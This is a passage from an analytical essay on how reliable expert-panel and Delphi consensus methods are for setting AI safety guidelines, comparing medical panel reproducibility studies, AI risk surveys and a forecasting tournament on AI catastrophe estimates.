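Researchers have no standard threshold for consensus. *Consensus-based guidelines for emotional intelligence interventions for first-year higher education students* gives the usual range as 50 to 95 per cent, and *Development of Public Health Core Outcome Sets* puts the median in published studies at 75 per cent. The *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting consensus studies, recommends that organisers set the threshold in advance and explain it. It suggests that a panel may want high agreement where a mistake could do severe harm, as with infection control in surgery. Mistakes in many AI safety guidelines could also do severe harm.

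Murphy and colleagues warn that the stricter the definition of agreement, the more "anodyne" the results. If it is too strict, either nothing passes or only statements of little interest do. They class this as common sense rather than a research finding, but the AI study partly supports it. Its experts agreed that the developers of general-purpose models bear a high degree of responsibility for most of the risks, which would surprise few regulators. They found it harder to agree on groups in the middle, where a regulator might want more help. On discrimination by AI systems, for example, one expert held cloud and data companies highly responsible because they decide which bias checks their customers can buy and at what price. Another could not see how to hold them responsible for anything without giving up privacy.

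When a panel falls short of the threshold for consensus, organisers may be tempted to change the test. *Monitoring Vital Signs*, a study that developed an early-warning chart for hospital wards, began by requiring ratings on a scale from 0 to 9 to fall within a band fixed in advance, such as 7–9. In the final round it also accepted ratings within any three-point range, so a panel split between 6, 7 and 8 could count as agreeing. The study also describes discarding the highest and lowest rating for each item. On a panel of nine in which eight people rate a proposal 7 or more and one rates it 2, this would remove the only objection. The objector may be mistaken, but may also be the only member who has seen the model fail. Murphy and colleagues found clear research evidence that leaving out people with extreme views can greatly change what a guideline recommends.

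Other studies reword the statement. In *Co-design to consensus*, a Delphi study about therapy for young children with speech and language disorders, a steering group reworded statements that most members supported but that missed the 75 per cent threshold, and put them to the panel again. The group used members' comments and had announced the procedure beforehand, so the rewording may well have improved the statements. But a statement can also win more votes by becoming vaguer. A panel that rejects "pause at 20 points" might accept "take appropriate action if risk rises substantially", and a reader who saw only the percentages would take this for progress.

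A limit on strong dissent guards against some of this. The *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* required more than 80 per cent of members to agree with an item and fewer than 10 per cent to disagree strongly. Under that rule, 10 per cent of members can block an item by strongly disagreeing, even if everyone else agrees.

### How the wording steered the answers

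Two experts who give the same rating may be judging different kinds of harm, because the severity scale in Saeri's study covered ten. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, or a lasting authoritarian takeover of the world. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after the trial run because estimates of existing damage already exceeded it. They left the top of the next level down at $10 billion, so the scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion. One expert asked how to rate such a loss.

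The scale also leaves it unclear whether small losses add up. Several anonymous comments, possibly from one person, count $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because it comes to $100 billion over five years. On that reading, AI-assisted fraud may already be a catastrophe, and the right probability is close to 100 per cent. An expert who imagined a single $100 billion disaster would give a much lower probability. Another expert worked out that putting a million software engineers on $100,000 a year out of work for just one year would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

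The scale also equates financial losses and deaths inconsistently. Its threshold for catastrophe is $100 billion or a million deaths, which works out to $100,000 per death. Two levels down, the threshold for "substantial" harm is $1 million or one death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

One death is also enough to put a risk at level 3. Some experts therefore gave the two lowest levels little or no probability, citing suicides linked to chatbots or deaths in the war in Ukraine. An expert who reads the scale this way must give an average severity of at least 3 to any risk that has already killed someone. The highest average in the study was 3.49, so typical scores may depend largely on the team's decision to put a single death at level 3.

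Experts also differed over whether to count all the harm in which AI plays a part, or only the harm that AI adds. One gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that is less accurate for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance would not cover, so it is unclear how many deaths to blame on the formula. When Slattery (2026), a member of the team, announced the study in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, similarly wondered whether the probabilities would change much if the questions covered all causes and not just AI. If not, the experts may have been describing dangers that would exist anyway.

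Experts also interpreted the word "responsible" differently. One rated governments and regulators as only "minimally responsible" for fraud, reasoning that nobody calls a judge responsible for the crimes that come to court. Others gave governance bodies high ratings because they can make and enforce binding rules. The survey records these experts as disagreeing, even though they may want the same laws. When rating the risk concerning the welfare of AI systems, some experts considered harm to the systems and others considered harm to people who wrongly believe that AI can suffer. The team left that risk out of the main figures, although it is still one of the 24 in the headline results.

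The team kept the description of pragmatic efforts short because they feared that figures such as a share of national income would anchor the experts' answers. Each expert therefore had to imagine a policy. One objected to the phrase "cost-effective", saying that nuclear engineers don't skimp on safety to save money. Another noticed that their estimate fell by about five points between the scenarios, and asked whether people just like to take off a round number such as 5 or 10. Saeri and colleagues report that the largest reductions were between eight and ten points.

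More precise questions would remove much of this confusion, but the survey would need many more of them, and it was already long. Precise wording would not solve every problem, either. Murphy and colleagues found some evidence that people are less reliable at judging situations that rarely or never occur in practice, and a worldwide AI catastrophe is such a situation.

### A Delphi that looks for disagreement

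Organisers can also use the method to find out where experts differ. The policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff described in 1970, is for questions that have no single right answer. Its organisers recruit people with different outlooks and try to bring out the full range of arguments. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, December 2025) reports a policy Delphi on European AI governance, run in mid-2024.

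The team invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, companies and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both, since new people could join halfway. The team described the first-round results to the second-round panel only in general terms. They wanted a wide range of views more than a settled one, but as a result the study is closer to two linked surveys and can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

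The experts rated separately how likely and how desirable many developments were. Strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable to 86 per cent of them, but only 28 per cent thought it likely. If they had given such a proposal one overall rating, nobody could tell whether a low score meant that they disliked the idea or thought it unlikely. The format of a question also mattered. Public participation came last when the experts had to rank priorities, although several praised it in their comments. The experts found the ranking questions hard to answer, and the team dropped them from the second round.

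Fifty-eight per cent of participants agreed that the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, 21 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent were neutral. This fell short of the 60 per cent the team required for even a low level of consensus. A regulator would want to know about this split before drafting a rule, but organisers who wanted only agreed statements might have dropped the item.

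Consensus rules can also mislead. Ojanen and colleagues report "high" consensus when more than 80 per cent of answers fall into two neighbouring categories, even if one of them is neutral. When asked whether governments would soon severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons, 41 per cent of respondents said this was unlikely and 41 per cent were neutral, which counted as high consensus. The team remark that they found more agreement, or at least neutrality, than they had expected. This is probably partly because their rule counts neutral answers towards consensus.

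In the second round, 80 per cent of the panel opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice for general-purpose AI. Only one person on that panel came from industry. The researchers caution that the panel's makeup may have increased its confidence in formal regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what a panel with more company staff would have recommended.

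### A ranking of risks is not yet a guideline

Saeri and colleagues asked experts what could go wrong and who should deal with it, but not which measures would work, what they would cost or what side effects they might have. The difference between the study's two scenarios shows how much the experts expect unspecified efforts to help, but a guideline has to specify what to do. A company that learns that weapons and cyberattacks rank near the top still doesn't know which tests to run on its model, or what result should stop a release.

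The ranking may not be the right order in which to tackle the risks. The team point out that a moderate risk with an easy fix may deserve attention before a severe one that nobody knows how to reduce.

The study's public web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than the survey did. It says the findings imply that AI needs stronger controls, enforceable rules and more international coordination. These proposals are reasonable, and some experts argued for regulation in their comments, but the panel never rated any of them. The page also states that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The paper, however, describes its percentages as a summary of what the experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They are not reliable enough for a regulator to apply an engineering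 safety limit to them, partly because the experts could not agree on what $20 billion a year meant.

The team suggests a separate Delphi study of how effective and practical different measures are. To produce a guideline, that study would need to ask the panel about specific actions, such as holding back a model once it raises novices' success rate on a dangerous task by 20 percentage points. Experts who agree that developers are responsible may still disagree about that threshold.

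## Whether a second panel would reach the same result

A regulator who adopts one panel's threshold assumes that nine other experts would have chosen a similar one. Medical researchers have tested this assumption a few times by running several panels at once. How reassuring their results look depends a good deal on how one measures agreement.

### Why 92 per cent agreement may not be very good

The simplest measure of agreement between two panels is the percentage of questions they answer the same way. Suppose two panels judge the same 100 scenarios in which a surgeon might operate, and each panel calls surgery inappropriate in ten of them. If they give the same verdict on 92 scenarios, their agreement is 92%.

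| | Second panel: inappropriate | Second panel: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel: inappropriate | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First panel: acceptable | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Panels that picked their ten at random would also agree most of the time, because both would accept most operations. The chance that both reject a given scenario would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, and the chance that both accept it would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Luck alone would therefore produce 82 per cent agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the panels have used:

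kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A kappa of 0 means the panels agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree on everything.

Most of the 92 per cent agreement comes from the 86 operations to which neither panel objected. Of the 14 operations that at least one panel rejected, both rejected only six. If the first panel rejects an operation, there is a 40 per cent chance that the second would have allowed it, which matters a great deal to anyone using the panel to find bad operations.

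Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If each panel had rejected 50 scenarios instead of ten and they had still agreed on 92, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent and kappa 0.84. Kappas for rare and common verdicts are therefore hard to compare. Researchers usually call values from 0.2 to 0.4 "fair" and those from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but these are only conventions, and a regulator can't tell from them how much disagreement is tolerable.

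### Three panels at once

In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) convened three parallel RAND/UCLA panels for coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart through surgery or by widening an artery) and three for hysterectomy (removal of the womb). They used stratified random sampling to draw nine-member panels from experts nominated by specialist societies, so that each panel had a mix of specialties. The panels for each treatment independently rated the same scenarios.

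The researchers then asked whether the panels agreed on which scenarios made a procedure inappropriate, since performing it in those cases is overuse. For the heart procedure, they also asked whether the panels agreed on which scenarios made it necessary, since failing to perform it in those cases is underuse.

| Verdict | Agreement among the three panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure inappropriate | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
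| Heart procedure necessary | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

The heart panels agreed slightly more often about what was inappropriate than about what was necessary, yet the kappa for inappropriate use is far lower, probably because they called few scenarios inappropriate. If the three-way kappa works like the formula above, the figures imply that the average panel called only about one scenario in 18 inappropriate. The kappa of 0.83 for necessary use implies a much more even split between necessary and not necessary, so chance explains less of the agreement.

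Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the procedures. The proportion of cases classed as inappropriate was twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's, while the proportion classed as necessary varied by only 20 per cent.

Two panels can agree on 95 per cent of scenarios and still produce rates that differ twofold, if the rates are low. If one panel rejects five scenarios out of 100 and another rejects the same five plus five more, they agree on 95. But if patients are spread evenly across the scenarios, the first panel finds that 5 per cent of treatments were inappropriate and the second finds 10 per cent. The same disagreement matters less when the numbers are larger. If one panel calls 50 scenarios necessary and another calls the same 50 and ten more necessary, they disagree twice as often as in the first case, but the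 second panel's total is only a fifth higher.

Real patients are not spread evenly across the scenarios, which can widen the gap further. Some scenarios describe patients whom doctors see every week, while others are rare. Two panels that differ on one common scenario may disagree about more patients than two panels that differ on 20 rare ones.

Shekelle and colleagues called the method "far from perfect". They thought its criteria might be useful for comparing groups of patients, but should not by themselves decide an individual's care. This distinction is sensible because a strict panel is strict with every hospital, so its criteria may still show which hospitals operate too readily. But whether 5 or 10 per cent of operations are judged unjustified depends on the panel, and the advice to a borderline patient may too.

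The experiment also made agreement more likely, because all the panels for a given treatment rated the same list of scenarios. A second organisation writing its own guideline would probably choose its own questions and summarise the evidence in its own way, so its results could differ more.

### Panels that do not meet

The meeting makes a RAND/UCLA panel expensive. Tobacman (1999), in *Reproducibility of Measures of Overuse of Cataract Surgery by Three Physician Panels*, compared a panel of eye specialists with two panels of mixed specialties. One of the mixed panels met, and the other worked only by mail. All three panels rated 2,894 scenarios, and the researchers matched the records of 1,020 patients to those scenarios.

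| | Eye specialists | Mixed panel that met | Mixed panel by mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios rated inappropriate | 0.4% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Patients' surgery inappropriate | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Patients' surgery uncertain | 8% | 7% | 26% |
| Patients' surgery appropriate | 92% | 92% | 70% |

The eye specialists and the mixed panel that met both approved 92 per cent of the operations in the patients' records. But the mixed panel rejected about 190 scenarios and the eye specialists only about a dozen. Tobacman suggests that the two panels may agree about patients only because surgeons in the study rarely operated on people in the disputed scenarios. If surgeons operated more freely, the same two sets of criteria could give very different results. Across all the scenarios, agreement among the three panels had a weighted kappa of 0.53.

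The panel that worked by mail differed mainly in how many cases it left uncertain, perhaps because it never met. *Panellist consistency in the assessment of medical appropriateness* (McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues, 1996), a Dutch study of heart procedures, compared the verdicts of 12 specialists before and after a two-day meeting. Most of the verdicts that changed moved from "equivocal" to a clear yes or no, and few moved the other way. A panel without a meeting would miss this step. Its verdicts aren't necessarily worse, since members who meet may become more decisive because they learn of evidence they had overlooked or just because they want to settle the matter. The two mixed panels also had different members, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of meeting.

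For *Conducting Online Expert panels* (2011), RAND researchers ran four panels online. They contacted 259 professionals and randomly divided the 119 who agreed to take part into panels of 19, 21, 39 and 40, with a similar balance of practitioners and researchers in each. Each panel decided which of 11 features were important to the definition of "continuous quality improvement", a term that hospitals use loosely for attempts to improve care. Members rated the features in the first week, saw their panel's ratings and discussed them anonymously in the second, and rated the features again in the third. A panel accepted a feature if more than two-thirds of its members rated it above 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

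All four panels accepted three features and rejected two, so they reached the same verdict on five of the 11. Of the other six, five were each accepted by three panels and one by two. Any two panels agreed on 71 per cent of the features on average. Because the panels accepted about two-thirds of the features overall, chance alone would produce about 55 per cent agreement. The four-way kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.36.

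Discussion brought members of the same panel closer together, but it did not bring the panels closer to one another. Within panels, the spread around the median fell in 36 of 43 comparisons. In the first week, before anyone had seen other people's ratings, all four panels gave the same verdict on seven of the 11 features. At the end they did so on only five, and kappa, calculated by the same formula, had fallen from about 0.58 to 0.36. With so few features, the drop could be due to chance, and about a dozen people left between the two ratings. But it is also what one would expect if each panel settled on the view of whoever argued best in its own discussion. An organiser who saw only one panel would have taken the growing agreement as a good sign.

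The study also shows that comparing only two panels can mislead. One pair agreed on every feature at the end, while the two smallest panels had a kappa of 0.24. An organiser who ran only the first pair would have concluded that the procedure was perfectly reproducible.

### How good is good enough

Reviewers have judged the RAND/UCLA method more favorably than its first testers did. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*, examined 37 studies of surgical procedures. Kappas between panels ranged from 0.52 to 0.83, which the review describes as moderate to very good. When researchers repeated the ratings to check their stability over time, kappas ranged from 0.64 to 0.81.

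The between-panel range covers heart surgery and hysterectomy and is almost the same as the range from the 1998 experiment, so the review probably adds little independent evidence on this point. Shekelle also co-wrote the review. The more favourable verdict seems to reflect a different purpose. Lawson and colleagues judged whether the method is good enough to study how surgery rates vary from place to place, which is roughly the use the 1998 study had already endorsed.

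*SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) reports that RAND panels vary much less than doctors who decide independently. The Dutch study helps to explain why. Between the two rounds, individual specialists changed between 3.5 and 17.9 per cent of their ratings by at least three points, and one of them moved 236 ratings from one end of the scale to the other. Yet between 89 and 92 per cent of the panel's verdicts stayed the same, and none switched from inappropriate to appropriate or the reverse. One member's mistakes or changes of mind have little effect on a median. However, the same 12 people gave both sets of ratings, so their consistency doesn't show what 12 other specialists would have decided.

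This is a reasonable argument for a regulator to consult a panel rather than a single adviser, but a much weaker one for assuming that experts in general would choose the panel's exact threshold.

### Which questions reproduce well

In *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) conjecture that panels are most reliable when they can extrapolate from solid evidence and judge by fairly objective outcomes. They rate the reliability of the 1998 heart panels as good on appropriateness and excellent on necessity, but that of the hysterectomy panels as "less than adequate". The conjecture is plausible because a heart operation can prolong life and researchers can count deaths, while the case for a hysterectomy may depend on how much pain or bleeding a woman is willing to tolerate.

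The case that better evidence makes panels more reliable is weaker than the manual suggests. Both sets of panels answered only one question in common, about inappropriate use, and their kappas were 0.52 and 0.51. The heart panels had higher raw agreement, but they also had more scenarios that everybody accepted, which would raise raw agreement. Their kappa of 0.83 was for necessity, which the hysterectomy panels did not assess. Even if the heart panels were more reliable, two procedures are too few to show that better evidence was the cause.

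Panels that write instructions, as most AI panels do, can also produce different instructions from the same evidence. At a health maintenance organisation, an insurer that also provides care, three groups of primary-care doctors received the same articles and first drafts, and each wrote a step-by-step guide to treating indigestion and another to treating sinusitis. On a similarity scale from 0 (different) to 10 (identical), the indigestion guides averaged 6.1 and the sinusitis guides 1.9. The indigestion guides all recommended trying acid-reducing medicine first for most patients, and they had very similar rules for when to look inside the stomach with a camera. The sinusitis guides all recommended trying antibiotics first, but one group had quite different rules for when to order an X-ray.

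Even a single panel can appear to contradict itself on borderline cases. Fitch and colleagues describe a Spanish panel on heart procedures that met again to review 90 possible contradictions among its verdicts on some 2,000 scenarios. Most were close calls that would have come out differently if one or two members had changed their ratings slightly. A second panel with slightly different members would probably also reach different verdicts on many such cases.

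In the example of the novices and the dangerous laboratory task, two panels would probably agree that a company should hold back a model that raises novices' success rate by 60 percentage points, and that it could release one that raises the rate by 1 point. They would be less likely to agree about an increase of 15 points. A guideline has to set its threshold somewhere in that middle range, where a second panel is least likely to reach the same answer as the first.

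When few models exceed a threshold, two panels can agree on most models but still disagree on which releases to stop. Suppose one panel sets the threshold at 15 points and another at 25. Of 20 new models, 17 score below both thresholds, one scores above both, and two score between them. The panels agree on 18 models, or 90 per cent, but the first would stop three releases and the second only one. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.46.

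### What AI has instead of a second panel

No well-known experiment has had separate panels draw up AI safety recommendations from the same material. Saeri and colleagues questioned a single panel of 272 experts, and Ojanen and colleagues questioned a single panel of 29 in their European study. Neither panel can serve as a repeat of the other because they answered different questions.

People sometimes point instead to the overlap among published AI principles. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 sets of principles and guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of them, but no principle appeared in all 84, and the same words had different meanings in different documents.

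The agreement among these documents is weak evidence of reproducibility. The committees could read one another's work, and copying a principle from an earlier list does not confirm it. They also did not all answer the same questions. A committee that left out privacy may have rejected it as a principle, taken it for granted or simply been writing about something else, and we cannot calculate a meaningful kappa without knowing which. The principles are also so general that they are easy to agree on. Two committees can both endorse transparency even if one wants companies to publish every failed safety test and the other would accept a short summary.

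Comparing successive editions of the same document, such as the two editions of the Singapore Consensus, is no better a test, because the later writers start from the earlier text.

A large Delphi study offers a better substitute for a second panel, because its organisers can divide the panel afterwards and compare the parts. In a similar test, Manyara (2024) drew smaller samples from three completed Delphi surveys and checked how often these reproduced the full survey's results. Samples of 60 people did so for 81 per cent of items on average, and increasing the sample from 80 to 160 people added only 3 percentage points. Samples of 20 to 30 people from a single group, such as one profession, reproduced the results for between 64 and 77 per cent of items.

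Saeri and colleagues could split their experts into random halves in the same way, with very little extra work. The first-round ratings would give the fairest comparison, since the shared feedback in later rounds would inflate agreement between the halves. Some comparisons would still be unreliable because few experts rated the item. For environmental harm, each half would contain only about 17 raters. Splitting a single panel also can't show whether separate discussions would have made the halves diverge, as may have happened in the RAND online study.

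### A parallel test for an AI guideline

Some medical teams now plan a second panel from the start. The research protocols *Engaging Patients and Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases* and *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care* each describe two online panels whose results the researchers will compare. An AI safety institute or standards body could do the same, preferably with more than two panels.

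For the threshold on dangerous laboratory help, the organisers would first replace the question "how large a rise is too large?" with a list of specific scenarios. They would get 100 scenarios by combining five sizes of rise, five dangerous tasks, safeguards that have or have not withstood attack, and a model that the public can or cannot download. Members would rate each scenario from 1 to 9 on whether the developer should hold the model back.

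The organisers should choose sizes of increase on which they expect experts to split. If each panel rejects only ten of 100 scenarios, a kappa of 0.56 has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.3, so the true level of agreement could be anywhere from poor to very good. If each panel rejects about half, the margin falls to roughly 0.16. To get that margin when each panel rejects only one scenario in ten, the organisers would need more than 300 scenarios. These margins are approximate because the calculation treats each scenario as a separate test of the panels.

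Four panels of nine would need 36 experts and give six pairs to compare. The organisers would randomly allocate candidates from each background (universities, AI companies, government testing bodies, laboratory safety) so that each panel had a similar mix. All four panels would receive the same briefing and work during the same weeks, with no contact between them. Three panels, the number Shekelle and colleagues used, would need 27 experts and still avoid relying on a single pair that might agree by chance.

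For a Delphi study without meetings, Manyara's results suggest panels of at least 60 people. Four such panels would need 240 people, fewer than Saeri and colleagues recruited for one. But Saeri's experts could skip risks, and in a parallel test everyone would have to rate the same items, so the list would have to be short or the experts willing to rate a long one.

Finding enough people may be the main obstacle to running a second panel. *Prioritising Recommendations for Conversion to Living Mode in the Australasian Bronchiolitis Guideline*, a study of advice on a lung infection in infants, notes that Delphi results can be hard to replicate because they depend on who is on the panel. Its team could not run two panels because the group was too small. The same might happen with a narrow AI question, such as how to test whether a model hides its abilities. Time should be less of a problem, since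 the four RAND online panels finished in three weeks with unpaid members.

The organisers should also decide in advance what would count as success. The rare-disease protocol accepts 70 per cent agreement as adequate reproducibility, but requires a kappa of at least 0.41 for the online method to count as reliable. The second test is needed because the RAND online panels, with average agreement of 71 per cent, would have passed the first and failed the second. The protocol describes its kappa requirement as conservative, because earlier panels have rarely exceeded a moderate kappa.

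A regulator would learn most from applying each panel's verdicts to real models, as Shekelle and colleagues did with patients. The organisers could take the test results of 20 or 30 recent models and count how many releases each panel would have stopped. If the four totals were 3, 3, 4 and 3, the regulator could adopt the guideline with some confidence that it did not depend on who was invited. It should also check that the panels picked the same models, since panels with equal totals could have stopped different ones. If the totals were 1, 3, 4 and 8, a high percentage of agreement across all the scenarios would do little to reassure the companies or the public.

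The panels' disagreements are useful too. The RAND online team proposed keeping the three features that every panel accepted, dropping the two that every panel rejected, and further discussing the five that three panels accepted. A regulator could likewise immediately adopt the rules that all four panels agree on. If three panels would stop a release at 10 points and the fourth only at 20, the regulator could publish both figures and explain why it chose one.

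## How the choice of panel members changes the result

The three hysterectomy panels disagreed on about a quarter of the scenarios, although the researchers had given each a similar mix of specialties. A different mix can change the result further, often in a direction that is predictable from the members' jobs.

### People favour the procedures they perform

In medicine, the best-supported finding about panel membership is that clinicians who perform a procedure are more likely to judge it appropriate than clinicians who don't. Hutchings and Raine (2006) drew this conclusion in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments*, which covered 22 studies of differences between members of the same group and 30 studies of differences between groups. They also found that people who have to meet a set of performance criteria judge those criteria more harshly than other people do. Judgements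 from different countries showed no clear pattern. The review found little general evidence on how members' characteristics other than specialty affect the result.

Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, measured the size of the specialty effect. They put 263 general practitioners (GPs) and 83 mental health professionals into 20 groups, half of them mixed and half GPs only. Members rated 64 scenarios from 1 to 9 on whether a treatment was a good option for a patient with chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome or chronic back pain. The table shows the statistical model's estimates of the gap between the two professions' ratings for patients with chronic fatigue, before members saw each other's answers.

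| Treatment | GPs' ratings compared with mental health professionals' |
|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.2 points lower |
| Behavioural therapy | 0.6 points lower |
| Brief psychodynamic therapy | 0.3 points higher |
| Antidepressants | 0.3 points higher |

Age and sex mattered much less. For example, women gave higher ratings when told to assume ideal resources, while men did not. But Carpenter and colleagues tested 18 such combinations of factors in each model without correcting for the number of tests, so about one would look significant by chance. They think the age and sex differences are unlikely to matter except at the margin.

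Replacing one panel member can change the result, even when the members' ratings differ by only one point. Suppose every GP rates a therapy 6 and every specialist rates it 7. A panel of five GPs and four specialists has a median of 6, which the RAND/UCLA method treats as uncertain. If a specialist replaces one GP, the median becomes 7 and the therapy counts as appropriate.

Discussion removes only part of the effect. In Carpenter's groups, a member who started one point above the group's median typically came down by about 0.3 points in the second round. But the mental health professionals' views of cognitive behavioural therapy also improved slightly more than the GPs' did. Together, these figures imply that roughly one point of the original 1.2-point gap remained.

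Clinicians may favour their own procedures because they earn money or status from them, because people who believe in a treatment choose to train in it, or because they have seen it work. Having seen it work would make them better judges, but earning money or status from it would make them worse. Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman (2006) point out in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review for the World Health Organization, that knowing different panels reach different recommendations doesn't tell us which panel is right.

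### Why a uniform panel agrees more easily

Panel members who have the same training and daily routine will often agree before they meet. Suppose nine specialists rate a procedure on a scale of 1 to 9, and their ratings are 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9. All nine ratings fall in the top third of the scale, so the panel agrees that the procedure is appropriate. Now suppose clinicians from other fields take four of the seats, and the ratings are 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, which still counts as appropriate, but only five ratings are in the top third, so the panel no longer counts as agreeing.

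An organiser who wants a clear recommendation will find the first panel easier to work with. But its agreement is weak evidence of what other professions think, and those professions may have to carry out the guideline or live with its effects. In the cataract study, for example, a hospital with only the eye specialists' list would not have known about most of the operations that the mixed panels rejected.

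Fretheim and colleagues, who rely largely on the 1998 review for the UK health service, report that mixed groups usually make better decisions but that conflict between members can spoil the benefit. Hutchings and Raine also prefer panels with several specialties because these can take account of a wider range of opinion, an argument that rests more on logic than on measured accuracy.

The same evidence suggests that an organiser's choice of professions matters more than the choice of individuals within them. Fretheim and colleagues report that the choice of individuals has some influence on the outcome but "not a great deal", though few studies have tested this. They also report that a group's judgements probably become much less reliable below about six members and improve only slowly above about 12.

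In AI safety, the kind of risk work a person does may be the closest equivalent to a medical specialty. A panel of people who design tests for dangerous capabilities would probably agree that such tests should decide whether a model goes on sale. Lawyers might put more trust in liability, and security engineers in protecting the model from theft. No experiment has compared such panels, but researchers have compared AI experts with professional-standard forecasters from outside the field, and the two groups differed by far more than a point on a nine-point scale.

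### A tournament between experts and forecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Just over half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting contests. The rest were experts, including specialists in AI. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons to encourage participants to persuade one another.

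The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for questions beyond 2030 they also asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. They scored participants on how close those predictions came. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median answers for two questions. The first is about catastrophe, meaning that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The second is about extinction, which includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

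| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters gave these answers at the end of the tournament, after months of discussion. The experts' probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was still 35 times the superforecasters', and their probability of one by 2100 was nearly six times as high.

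Most of the disagreement between the two groups was probably about what powerful AI would do, rather than when it would arrive. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The assumption narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold.

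Their priorities differed much less. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI in only one of the two surveys, when asked to allocate $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on prevention. A panel's ranking of priorities may therefore depend less on who its members are than its probability estimates do. But a regulator setting a threshold for stopping a model's release needs something closer to probability estimates.

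### How the two groups' forecasts turned out

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

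On the AI questions alone, the experts did better, although both groups underestimated progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
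| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and green technology, but they were closer to the truth only on AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts may have known more about AI, or they may have expected fast progress in general and happened to be right about AI. Four AI outcomes are too few to tell which, so the results are weak grounds for a panel on AI to listen mainly to AI experts.

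Participants who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about the long-term risks of disaster than those who did badly. An organiser therefore can't settle the argument about those risks by giving more votes to people with good recent records.

Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between forecasters. The median forecast beat the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. However, individuals did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, and even the median did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, which suit such rules.

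Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24 per cent for the risk of extinction by 2100, compared with 3 per cent for all AI experts. That might be a reason to trust the lower figures, but the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting answers mainly because they could predict other superforecasters, many of whom have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

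### Eight weeks of argument

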